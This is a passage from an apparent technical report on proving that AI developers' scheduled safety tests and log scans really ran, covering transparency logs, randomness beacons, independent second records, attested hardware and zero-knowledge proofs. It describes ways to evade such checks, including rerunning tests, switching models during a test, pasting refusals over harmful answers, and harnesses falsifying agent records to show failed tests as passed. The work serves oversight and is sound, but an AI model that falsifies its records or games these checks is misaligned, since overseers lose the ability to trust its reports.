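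Dahlberg (2025) proposed the 8-out-of-15 policy on the same list for a set of witness devices. Möller replied that an attacker who controlled the log and one device could split the view, because seven honest witnesses would sign one version, the other seven would sign the other, and the compromised device would sign both. He still considered the policy a reasonable starting point. The easiest attack on these devices was probably through their software updates, and it could compromise all 15 as easily as one.

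His reply also shows a weakness in any formula that counts witnesses, because the number of separate parties controlling them is what matters. transparency.dev describes 15 witness devices, called ArmoredWitness, held by trusted custodians, but says that a single team, TrustFabric, backs the network with its reputation. Public witness services are still at an early stage. transparency.dev offers witnesses for trial use and is preparing its production witness, and IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page lists working test and staging witnesses, with a production one under construction.

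A developer of AI systems could ask its regulator, its insurer, a university and a competitor to act as witnesses, and let verifiers require signatures from three of the four. Each day the developer would send every witness a checkpoint and a proof of at most 480 bytes. To show verifiers two conflicting versions of the log, it would have to corrupt two of the witnesses, and the competitor would be unlikely to collude.

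The developer could still show the regulator a genuine but old checkpoint. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* lists these stale views as an unsolved problem. The problem is less serious for scheduled checks, because a regulator that expects 24 new scan records a day will soon notice that the log has stopped growing.

Bindschaedler and colleagues instead use a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. At the prices they assume, posting one root costs about $6.89 on Ethereum and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Posting daily would cost roughly $2,500 a year on Ethereum and less than $1 a year on the cheaper network. The verifier still has to know which account belongs to the developer, because otherwise the developer could post two series of roots from two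 accounts. The researchers concede that a transparency log or a timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already settled on an auditor.

### Dating a run from both sides

To show that a test ran on a certain Monday, the developer has to rule out both an earlier run and a later one. A trusted timestamp rules out a later run. The developer sends the hash of its results file to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. Witnesses' signatures also carry a time and can serve the same purpose. Brömme notes that such evidence shows that the data existed by the stated time, but not when the underlying event took place. A results file timestamped 10:20 on Monday could come from a test run the previous Thursday, before the developer switched to a less cautious model.

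A randomness beacon, a public service that issues unpredictable values at known times, can show the earliest time a file could have been created. NIST runs a prototype that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value comes with a number, a time, a signature and the hash of the previous value, so even NIST could not change an old value unnoticed. Nobody can know Monday's 09:00 value before it is published, so a file that contains it dates from 09:00 on Monday or later.

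However, Monday's value in the file shows that the test ran no earlier than Monday only if the value influenced the run, for example by selecting the questions. Otherwise, the developer could run the test on Thursday, wait for Monday's value and paste it into the finished results.

Suppose the developer replaces its fixed file of 400 questions with a bank of 4,000 and publishes the bank's hash before the year begins. It also publishes a rule that the first beacon value at or after 09:00 UTC each Monday selects that day's 400 questions. On 4 January 2027, the evidence builds up as follows.

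| Time (UTC) | Event | What a verifier can do in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | The beacon publishes its value | Look the value up in the beacon's archive |
| 09:01 | The test software derives the 400 questions | Repeat the selection and compare it with the results file |
| 09:02 to 10:12 | The model answers the questions | Read the answers |
| 10:15 | The developer adds the hash of the results file to its log | Recompute the hash and check the inclusion proof |
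| 10:20 | A timestamp authority and three witnesses sign | Check the signatures and their times |

If every comparison succeeds and the answers are genuine replies to that morning's requests, the run took place between 09:00 and 10:20.

A developer could still prepare by putting all 4,000 questions to the model on Thursday, at ten times the usual cost, and selecting the 400 answers it needs once the beacon value appears. To make this impractical, the beacon value can also be used to set details of each question, such as names, quantities and the language. With 1,000 variants of each question, the developer would have to prepare 4 million answers. Including the beacon value in every prompt would rule out preparation, but a long random string might let the model detect that it is being tested, which is the problem Rao and colleagues raised.

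The rule must also specify which published value to use. Suppose the developer has secretly run the whole bank of 4,000 requests and knows that its model complies with 120 of them. A random draw of 400 would contain 12 of those on average. If the developer could choose any of the 60 values published between 09:00 and 10:00, it could typically reduce that number to about 5 without altering any answers.

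The rule "the first value at or after 09:00" also works when a beacon fails to produce a scheduled value. CURBy, a newer beacon that draws its randomness from quantum measurements, succeeded in 99.7% of attempts over its first 40 days, according to Quantum Computing Report. At that rate, if failures are independent, there is about a 14% chance that at least one of 52 Monday attempts fails.

Someone working for the beacon's operator could leak a value early, and a chain of past values doesn't prevent that. A developer can reduce the risk by hashing together values from two beacons run by different organisations. NIST's prototype and CURBy would be an imperfect pair, because The Quantum Insider's *NIST-led Team Uses Quantum Mechanics to Make a Factory For Random Numbers* describes NIST as the leader of the CURBy team too. That team's protocol, though, allows several organisations to generate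 and certify values together.

A narrow window also limits reruns. If the test takes 70 minutes, a developer that dislikes its score has no time to run it again before 10:20. The developer could run three copies at once and keep the best, but the company hosting the model would then count 1,200 requests instead of 400. The window does not prevent fabrication, since software can make up 400 plausible answers in a few minutes.

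The hourly scan has no questions to select, but once the beacon value appears, the scanning program can hash it together with every log entry it was due to read. Nobody can compute that hash without the value and the complete entries, and a regulator who later receives the entries can repeat the calculation. This means nobody can complete the scan record in advance, as the officer in New York did when she filled in her round sheets at the start of her shift. The hash doesn't show that the program looked for anything in the entries. A beacon can also help set the times of the checks.

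### What these logs cost for AI agents, and what they omit

Several recent projects apply these methods to AI agents. *Right to History* (2026) applies Certificate Transparency's design to agents' actions at the operating-system level, and claims to be the first to do so. Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each action: what the model proposed, which rules applied, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent had read, which software versions were in use, and who delegated the task. They leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between providers and may be confidential.

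The computing overhead is small. On synthetic workloads, Agent Flight Recorder with chain, tree and blockchain postings switched on took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. In these tests, roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing a blockchain posting. In five real runs of a coding agent, totaling 38 events, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

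Other measurements are in the same range, although the machines and methods differ. Kao reports 28.4 microseconds per event on a single processor thread, also with synthetic data. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that chained recording took 93 times as long as adding an entry to an ordinary list in memory. It still handled about 44,600 events a second, or 22 microseconds each, whereas a single call to a model typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. For the imaginary developer's hourly scans, even 48 microseconds per record would take less than half a second of computing in a year.

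Large systems can run into other bottlenecks. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) seals each agent run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. In a trial with 314 machines, the server lost no records but accepted no more than 61.6 requests a second, and the slowest 1% took at least 26.8 seconds. The paper attributes the limit to how the server's worker processes handled requests. An operator of a very large fleet of agents would have to solve this problem, but it is hardly a reason for a developer who runs one weekly test to go without such a log.

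Confidentiality is a more serious objection to sharing logs, and the designs partly address it. Agent Flight Recorder chains only hashes and basic details, and encrypts each event's full content under a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and learn nothing about the content of the rest. *aiAuthZ* lets an operator erase old content while keeping its hash, so the chain still verifies. Nobody can then check the erased content, so an operator that has promised a yearly audit should not erase test results before the audit is over.

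Confidential logs with low overhead can still be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder protects only the events that reach it. Brömme, whose proposal has not been tested empirically, similarly warns that events may be missed or replaced before capture. Kao's proofs cover binding evidence to events and detecting tampering, but not completeness. Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured completeness in NovaFabric, which recorded every expected call to a model or tool but captured only 65% of the expected kinds of evidence across ten scenarios, because it does not yet handle some of them.

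A seal does not protect against invented runs. Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. More cryptography on the operator's own records would not expose missing entries either. Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints cannot reveal an event that the audited party never entered.

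## Why a log needs a second, independent writer

A log can have integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries since its keeper wrote them, and still be incomplete. In an example from Zhao, the log of the invented firm's email agent has signatures and a hash chain that all verify. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account.

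Nothing in the log is false, but it has no entry for the fourth email. The agent may have sent that email by a route it doesn't log, the software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor who had only the agent's log would not know that an email was missing from it.

### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao's proof that such a log can't settle the matter starts from a short lemma. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when a claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Suppose two histories would leave exactly the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule uses only the records, so it must return the same verdict for both. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong for one history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the other.

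To apply the lemma, take any history in which every email had a valid grant, and add one email without a grant that the agent's team leaves out of the log. The log is unchanged, so a sound rule that reads only this log can never return "supported". The same is true of a signed log with outside checkpoints, since the team never submitted the extra email.

The imaginary developer's Monday test has the same problem. In one case, the developer runs the test once and the model complies with 3% of the requests. In another, the developer runs it three times, gets 5%, 6% and 3%, and logs only the last run. Nobody can distinguish these cases by checking the log against the published register, because the register requires one record for that Monday and the log has one in both cases.

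Zhao's model rests on several assumptions:

- The audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents any.
- An independent writer is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it.
- The audited party cannot alter or forge the independent writer's records.
- An approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

The first assumption fails for scheduled checks, because a developer can invent a test run. The operator's own log is then weaker evidence, since more histories could have produced the same records. The results file could be identical whether the developer ran the test or a program made up 400 answers. By the same lemma, the operator's records alone cannot support even the claim that a run took place.

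Company structure can break the second and third assumptions. In Zhao's example, the independent writers are other teams at the same firm, and a manager in charge of all of them could tell them what to record. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose *HANSARD*, a design for investigating harm by groups of AI agents. They argue that nobody can defeat a dishonest record-keeper from within systems that one party controls. But a designer can have other parties keep records too, so that a false entry conflicts with theirs. Shared accounts and stolen passwords break the last assumption.

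Meeting all four conditions still doesn't guarantee a verdict of "supported". The proof shows that independent evidence is necessary, but that evidence isn't sufficient if some actions can bypass the independent writer.

### What agent software records today

For the *Hearsay* benchmark, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) first searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, for any record of a run that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. They found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind. The other three kept a log that could only be added to, but the framework itself wrote it, and in one case also computed a checksum over it.

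A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each. A model from another company also found no qualifying record, and its verdicts matched the first model's in 15 of the 16 cases. Two people rechecked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not this one. The audit left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues then tested what happens when a harness falsifies its own record. They added a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding tool, and modified aider to falsify entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it falsely recorded the model as saying that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because it covered whatever the harness had written.

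Records can also lose content when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs of unmodified SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the record, and 19 runs were missing at least one. SWE-agent had discarded 21 of the missing calls because they arrived together and 14 because it rejected an argument, while the other two are unexplained.

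The refused calls never took effect, so these gaps didn't hide completed actions. They would still matter to the imaginary developer's hourly scan, because a failed attempt to do something unauthorised is still worth knowing about. A scan could run on time, cover every line of such a log, and find no trace of the attempt. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

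Logs may also omit details of the actions they record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an earlier exercise in which researchers ran existing agent logs through a program that checks for policy violations. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

### How well readers spot an altered record

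Without a second record, an auditor might rely on a careful reader to notice something wrong. Dai and colleagues tested this with 115 records of coding runs. In a copy of each, they removed one item, changed one or added one that never happened. Three AI models, each from a different company, then judged originals and copies in separate sessions. Twenty people did the same, with three judging each record and the majority deciding.

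| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% comes with many false alarms. Suppose two of the imaginary developer's 52 weekly records were false. At these rates, Gemini would probably flag both, along with about 21 of the 50 genuine ones. Claude would flag one false record and two or three genuine ones, and the auditor could not tell that Claude had missed the other false record.

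The alterations were fairly careful, and cruder ones would be easier to detect. Dai and colleagues kept fixing their editing script until Claude, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. DeepSeek picked it 61% of the time, so the edits had left some traces.

The records were useful for other purposes. Given a record, the failing test's output and the final code changes, the models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated how many of their citations rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude classed 87% of its citations this way, when the true share was 69%. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. An AI auditor's confidence that it has corroborated a record is therefore poor evidence that it has actually done so.

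### Comparing two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues propose a second record, which they call a ledger, kept by software outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so the ledger records both. One program passes messages between the harness and the model and copies every request and reply. Another logs each process that starts, each file that changes, and the exit code that shows whether a process succeeded. *AgentSight* (2025) also observes agents from outside, at the network connection and the core of the operating system.

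The comparison works as follows:

1. Before seeing any record, the auditor fixes the rules for dividing it into units. A unit is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. The rules also list text that the harness may legitimately write by itself, such as an error message.
2. The auditor's program looks for each of the ledger's units in the harness's record. If the ledger has a unit that the record lacks, the harness omitted it.
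3. The program then looks for each of the record's units in the ledger. If the record has a unit that the ledger lacks, and the list doesn't excuse it, the harness invented or rewrote it.

The comparison found all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions in the 28 runs where aider wrote a false record. Later tests were harder because the program was given one unfamiliar record at a time, with no original to compare it with.

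| Records | Alterations found | Clean records flagged as containing inventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 with only the exemptions named beforehand) |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, two harnesses added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 results are more convincing than the DeepSeek results because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule before the GPT-5.5 runs began. In the DeepSeek test, they wrote some exemptions after reading the records, and without those exemptions the program would have flagged about a third of the clean records. When the program compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, it flagged all of them, so the zeros don't mean that the rules were too loose to catch anything. The search for omissions reported some in 15 of the 84 clean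 GPT-5.5 records, but these were calls that SWE-agent had dropped, so they really were missing.

Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add an invented statement to each of 100 records. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new wording but passed the other 35, which reused a sentence the model had said elsewhere in the run, because it checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. A stricter version, which largely allows each ledger entry to support only one unit, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but raised two false alarms on 21 clean records from one harness.

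A harness can also give the model itself false results. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues set up a harness to change a failed test to a pass before the result reached either the model or the record. The false result then entered the ledger as part of the messages to the model. But the ledger also held the test process's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

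Dai and colleagues report several limits to their study. They tested five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, with a single operator and at most seven minutes per run. The comparison doesn't cover prompts that the harness writes, since nobody else witnesses them. The output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the ledger holds only that call's exit code. One of the two alterations missed in the main GPT-5.5 test changed "failed" to "passed" in the output of a last tool call.

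For scheduled checks, the experiment's most important limit is that it assumes the operator is honest and treats only the harness as untrusted. An operator that controls the ledger can rewrite it. Dai and colleagues could partly check for this because the company that served GPT-5.5 kept its own copies of the model calls. For the three main harnesses, they retrieved copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the company returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls.

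### Second writers for the Monday test

A regulator checking on the developer needs a second record from outside the developer's company. Several organisations already handle part of the Monday test, and each could keep such a record.

| Second writer | What it can record | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gateway of the company that hosts the model | Each request and answer, the time, and the model version served | Runs on another host or on the developer's own machines |
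| The cloud provider's compute bill | How much computing each account used, and when | Which questions the developer asked and how the model answered |
| The server of an outside organisation that owns the test | The questions it sent and the answers it received | Which model produced the answers |

The gateway allows the fullest comparison. Suppose that on Monday 14 June 2027 the developer files 400 answers, nine of them harmful, a rate of 2.25%. The host's log for the test account has 412 answers. The auditor's program matches 397 of these to the developer's file, which leaves 15 unmatched in the host's log and three in the file.

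The three unmatched answers in the file are polite refusals, but the host's log has harmful answers to the same three questions. Someone has replaced them, and the true rate is 12 in 400, or 3%. The other 12 answers in the host's log are second attempts at questions after a connection failed. They are harmless in themselves, but the developer broke the protocol by not keeping records of both attempts.

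The program must match each question and its answer as a pair against the host's log, and count each of the host's entries only once. Models often refuse in the same words, so a log of 400 answers may contain the same refusal hundreds of times. A program that only checked whether the text appeared anywhere in the host's log would accept a refusal pasted over a harmful answer. The attacker found the same gap in Dai and colleagues' rules.

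A compute bill contains much less detail, but the provider already has a reason to get it right, since it loses money if it records too little use and the customer complains if it records too much. The bill is informative only if the test has its own account. If one test uses 400,000 tokens (the word fragments providers often charge for) and customers use 2 billion a day, the test is 0.02% of the total, far too little to notice. On a separate account, a Monday with no charge would be strong evidence that no test ran on that account, and a Monday with triple the usual charge would suggest that the developer ran it three times. A normal charge would prove little, because the developer could have spent the tokens on something else.

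An outside test owner, such as a university, could send the questions from its own server and grade the answers itself. The developer would then have no results file to falsify, but it might still recognise the university's account and send those requests to a more cautious model, so the host's record of the model version remains useful.

If the developer runs the model on its own machines, it also owns the gateway, so the gateway's log is only another internal record. The test owner's server is then probably the best choice. For the hourly scan, a company that stores the agents' logs could record which files the scanning program opened. That would expose a scan that read 10,000 of 40,000 entries but reported reading all 40,000, if the entries are in separate files or the company also records how much of each file the program read.

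When an agent uses many outside services, more parties could independently record its actions. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a design in which each service that receives a call from an agent signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt gives the type of action, the time, whether it succeeded, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log with witnesses. This design assumes that the owner wants to know the truth. In the Monday test, the owner is the developer, so the service would also have to encrypt a copy for the regulator.

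### Privacy, retention, failures and bypasses

A second record of everything that reaches a model would contain customers' conversations, and the Monday test doesn't justify giving those to a regulator. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and storage time. The host could give the regulator only the test account's entries. Those entries wouldn't show a rehearsal through an ordinary customer account, so the regulator could also ask the host to search all its traffic for the 400 questions and report only the number of matches.

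The host has to keep its logs long enough for an auditor to check them. If it deletes them after 30 days, its entry for 4 January 2027 will be gone when an auditor arrives the following January. An operator could also delay an investigation until the records expire. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping hashes for longer than the content they represent. With only the hashes, an auditor could still confirm that each answer in the developer's file matches one the host served. An unmatched hash would show that an answer was missing from the file, but not what the answer said.

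Matching by hash also requires identical text. Dai and colleagues' comparison reported omissions in six of 28 clean records from the cline harness, because cline had shortened long file contents when storing them. The developer and the host would need to agree on the exact format before the first test, or harmless differences would look like tampering.

The second writer can also fail. In one of Dai and colleagues' runs, millions of unusual characters in the agent's output crashed both programs that wrote the ledger. If the host's gateway lost an hour of its log, genuine answers from that hour would look fabricated. In Sardianos and colleagues' design, each recorder numbers its entries in sequence, so a deleted or lost entry leaves a gap. The verdict for a gap in the host's log should be "undecidable" until someone finds out what happened, since the developer may not have caused it.

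The technical overhead looks modest. Dai and colleagues' program added about one millisecond to a model call. Their ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although they calculate that 1.08 times would be enough. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it happens and keeps a tamper-evident record. Persuading someone to be the second writer may be harder. Figuera admits that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, and a hosting company may not want to help investigate its own customer. A regulator or a large buyer could address this by requiring such records for approval or purchase.

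Bypasses are the hardest to rule out. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues blocked all of the harness's network connections except the one through their logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in the 84 main runs. Nobody can isolate a whole company this way, so the developer could rehearse the test on a copy of the model in its own building, and the host would have no record of it. Figuera's receipts have a similar gap, because an agent that acts without calling any participating service produces no receipt.

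Sardianos and colleagues would have the operator publish a signed list, before the system starts work, of which known channels are recorded independently and which are not. For the Monday test, the list would name the host's gateway as a recorded channel and the developer's own machines as an unrecorded one. The regulator would then know that the records could reveal extra runs on the host but not on the developer's machines, and could accept that or ask for another witness.

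## Proving that the specified test ran on the specified model

The host's log of the Monday test identifies the model version that answered only by name. Somebody may have used different weights (the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds) under that name. If the developer runs the test on its own machines, there is no outside host to keep a log. In either case, the regulator needs evidence that ties the 400 answers to particular weights and questions.

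*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways in which a company that sells access to a model can secretly substitute something else, such as a smaller model, more coarsely rounded weights, a shortened context, a different hidden prompt, or a stored answer to an earlier request. Song focuses on companies that do this to save money. A developer facing a misuse test is more likely to switch to a cautious model during the test, but the evidence that exposes money-saving substitutions would also expose that switch.

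The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, usually a hash, so that "the specified model" refers to one exact set of numbers. It can then run the test inside hardware that signs a statement of what it ran, produce a mathematical proof that the answers came from the model, or let someone else rerun the model.

### Running the test inside attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The chip encrypts the TEE's memory to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there. It can also issue an attestation, a statement of which software the TEE loaded, signed with a key that never leaves the chip. In remote attestation, a distant verifier can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

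Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a testing protocol around TEEs. The developer supplies weights that it wants to keep secret, and an auditor supplies test software and questions that the developer should not see. The test then runs as follows:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image and creates a new pair of keys. The chip signs the public key together with hashes of the image.
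2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the image they expected.
3. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test software and questions, so that only this TEE can decrypt them.
4. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model's code or the auditor's code from interfering with the rest of the TEE.
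5. The TEE hashes the weights and the test, and the chip signs those hashes together with a single overall score.
6. The TEE publishes the score and the attestation in a public log, then shuts down.

In step 5, the paper's text binds the score to the hashes, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes. Implementers should follow the text, because otherwise the developer could attach any score to a genuine attestation.

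The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. Amazon's TEEs had no access to a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models, so the model ran on ordinary processor cores with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, then repeated the tests without a TEE and on a GPU, where the model ran at 16-bit precision.

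| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens a second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

On these figures, the TEE cost 48 times as much per token as the GPU and was 110 times slower. The paper gives the cost ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the four-core machine without a TEE. Isolation accounts for little of the gap, since the TEE was only 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores. It cost 2.2 times as much as that machine mainly because it needed a larger rented machine.

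If the imaginary developer's Monday test uses 400,000 tokens, one such TEE would take 60 hours to run it, while the GPU would take 33 minutes. On the TEE, a test that started on Monday morning would finish on Wednesday evening.

GPUs with built-in TEE support have since removed most of this slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. For a model with 229 billion parameters, the protection reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and by 2.8% to 3.6% on eight. With badly configured software, the loss was 30% to 40%. A 3% reduction would add about a minute to the 33-minute test.

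Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this kind of service, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports low overhead, at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs also supersede the April report in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that GPU TEEs were confined to a single GPU. All eight were in one machine, though, and the largest models may need several machines.

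Attestation reports from a GPU and the processor don't necessarily identify the model being run. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an NVIDIA GPU derives its signing key from a secret built into the chip and from measurements of its own firmware. Its report identifies the firmware and driver, which the verifier compares with the expected versions. The processor issues a separate report on the software it loaded. To identify the model, that software has to hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in what the chip signs.

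All of this depends on the hardware, and the verifier has to trust its manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in TEEs, so a verifier should refuse attestations from versions with known flaws. Asad and Grunseid assumed the TEEs were secure and measured only speed. According to the survey, manufacturers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks in exchange for low overhead. This may be tolerable for a company that rents a TEE from a large cloud provider, but it is more worrying when a developer tests its own model on its own premises, because the party with a reason to cheat has physical access to the machine. A data centre that the developer doesn't control would be a better place for the Monday test.

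Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on TEEs from different manufacturers, so that each verifier can choose which one to trust. But a single broken TEE could then leak the weights and the questions.

### A fresh challenge for every run

An attestation doesn't expire by itself. If the developer uses the same weights, software and questions on two Mondays and the model scores 3% both times, the signed hashes and scores will be identical. The developer could therefore run one genuine test on 4 January and submit its attestation for all 52 Mondays. Schnabl and colleagues note that a real system needs to prevent this kind of replay, but they leave prevention out of their description.

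The usual remedy is a nonce, a random number that the verifier sends just before the run. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a GPU includes the verifier's nonce in the report it signs. A regulator who isn't available every Monday at 09:00 can instead specify that the nonce be the randomness beacon's value for that minute.

The final signature should cover the nonce, the hashes and the score together. If only the start-up report contains the nonce, the developer can pair a new start-up report with an old score. The TEE's software should also wait for the nonce before it sends the model the first question. The verifier can check this in the public source code, and the attestation shows that this code ran. The published attestation still needs a timestamp to rule out a later run.

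A nonce alone doesn't prevent reruns, because the developer could start three TEEs at 09:00 and publish the best score. The auditor can prevent this by keeping the questions secret and encrypting them for only one TEE each Monday. The developer could still shut that TEE down or withhold a bad score, but that Monday's check would then count as missing.

### Proving the answers without revealing the weights

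A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. For a language model, the statement is that

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *W* is the weights behind a published commitment, *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, *r* is a random seed and *F* is the exact calculation that the model performs. The verifier sees the question, the answer and the commitment, but not the weights.

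*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applied such proofs to test results. A year later, Schnabl and colleagues called the approach orders of magnitude slower than their own. Zero-knowledge proofs have since become much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that works on a model with 400 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a prover for models with about 30 billion parameters the same month.

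To produce a proof, the developer first converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and commits to the converted weights. The developer then runs each question through the converted model, and a proving program records every multiplication, sum and rounding in tables of integers and commits to the tables. The rules of arithmetic become equations between table entries.

Checking every entry would be about as much work as running the model. The verifier instead relies on a property of polynomials. Solberg extends a table *f* with 2ⁿ entries to a polynomial in *n* variables:

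*f̃*(*r*) = Σ eq(*r*, *x*) *f*(*x*)

The sum runs over all positions *x* in the table, and *r* is a random point that the prover cannot choose. The factor eq(*r*, *x*) equals 1 when *r* is the position *x* and 0 when *r* is any other position, so the polynomial agrees with the table at every position. Two tables that differ in even one entry give different polynomials, which match at no more than a fraction *n*/*q* of all points, where *q* is the number of values that each coordinate of *r* can take. In Sable, *q* is about 2¹²⁴. For a table of 2³⁷ entries, roughly the number in one proof, a check at one random point would miss an altered entry less than once in 10³⁵ tries. Other steps add to the error, and Solberg puts the overall error probability at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

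Sable's arithmetic also wraps around to zero at 2,130,706,433. A prover could exploit this by claiming a sum that is wrong by exactly that amount, so Sable adds limits that keep every quantity below that number.

Reported proving times vary widely. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports the GPT-2 result, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports the one for an earlier system called VerInf. Solberg gives the other three.

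| System | Model | Tokens covered | Hardware | Proving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 | 32 processor threads | 526 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 | Not given | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | One H100 GPU | 223 seconds |
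| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds |

These systems don't all prove the same thing. FlashProve is fast partly because Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, FlashProve also checks only one token per request. It can instead check every token of a stored reply, but that option uses a looser standard and accepts a reply that someone has cut short. In a misuse test, a harmful answer might look harmless if it stopped after the first sentence. Sable checks every generated token and the rule for when to stop, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so for now Sable suits auditors of open-weight models.

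Proving the 400,000 tokens of the Monday test would take about an hour on one GPU at FlashProve's 110 tokens a second. If each request and its answer came to about 1,000 tokens, the 400 proofs would fill 7.5 GB, and a regulator with a 24-thread processor would need just under two hours to check them. This is practical for a weekly test. Proving every customer's answer would be much less practical, because Help Net Security reports that proving takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally.

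The larger problem is that the proof covers an integer (whole-number) version of the model, while developers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 floating-point replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's integer model at every token. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Small differences in wording may not affect how often a model complies with harmful requests, but the developer would have to show that separately. The developer could also avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to customers. Solberg's runs about as fast as an 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed when handling 32.

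Integer arithmetic helps with scheduled checks because, with a fixed seed, the same question always gives the same answer, so the developer can't rerun the test until it gets a better score. The verifier has to choose the seed, or the developer could try several.

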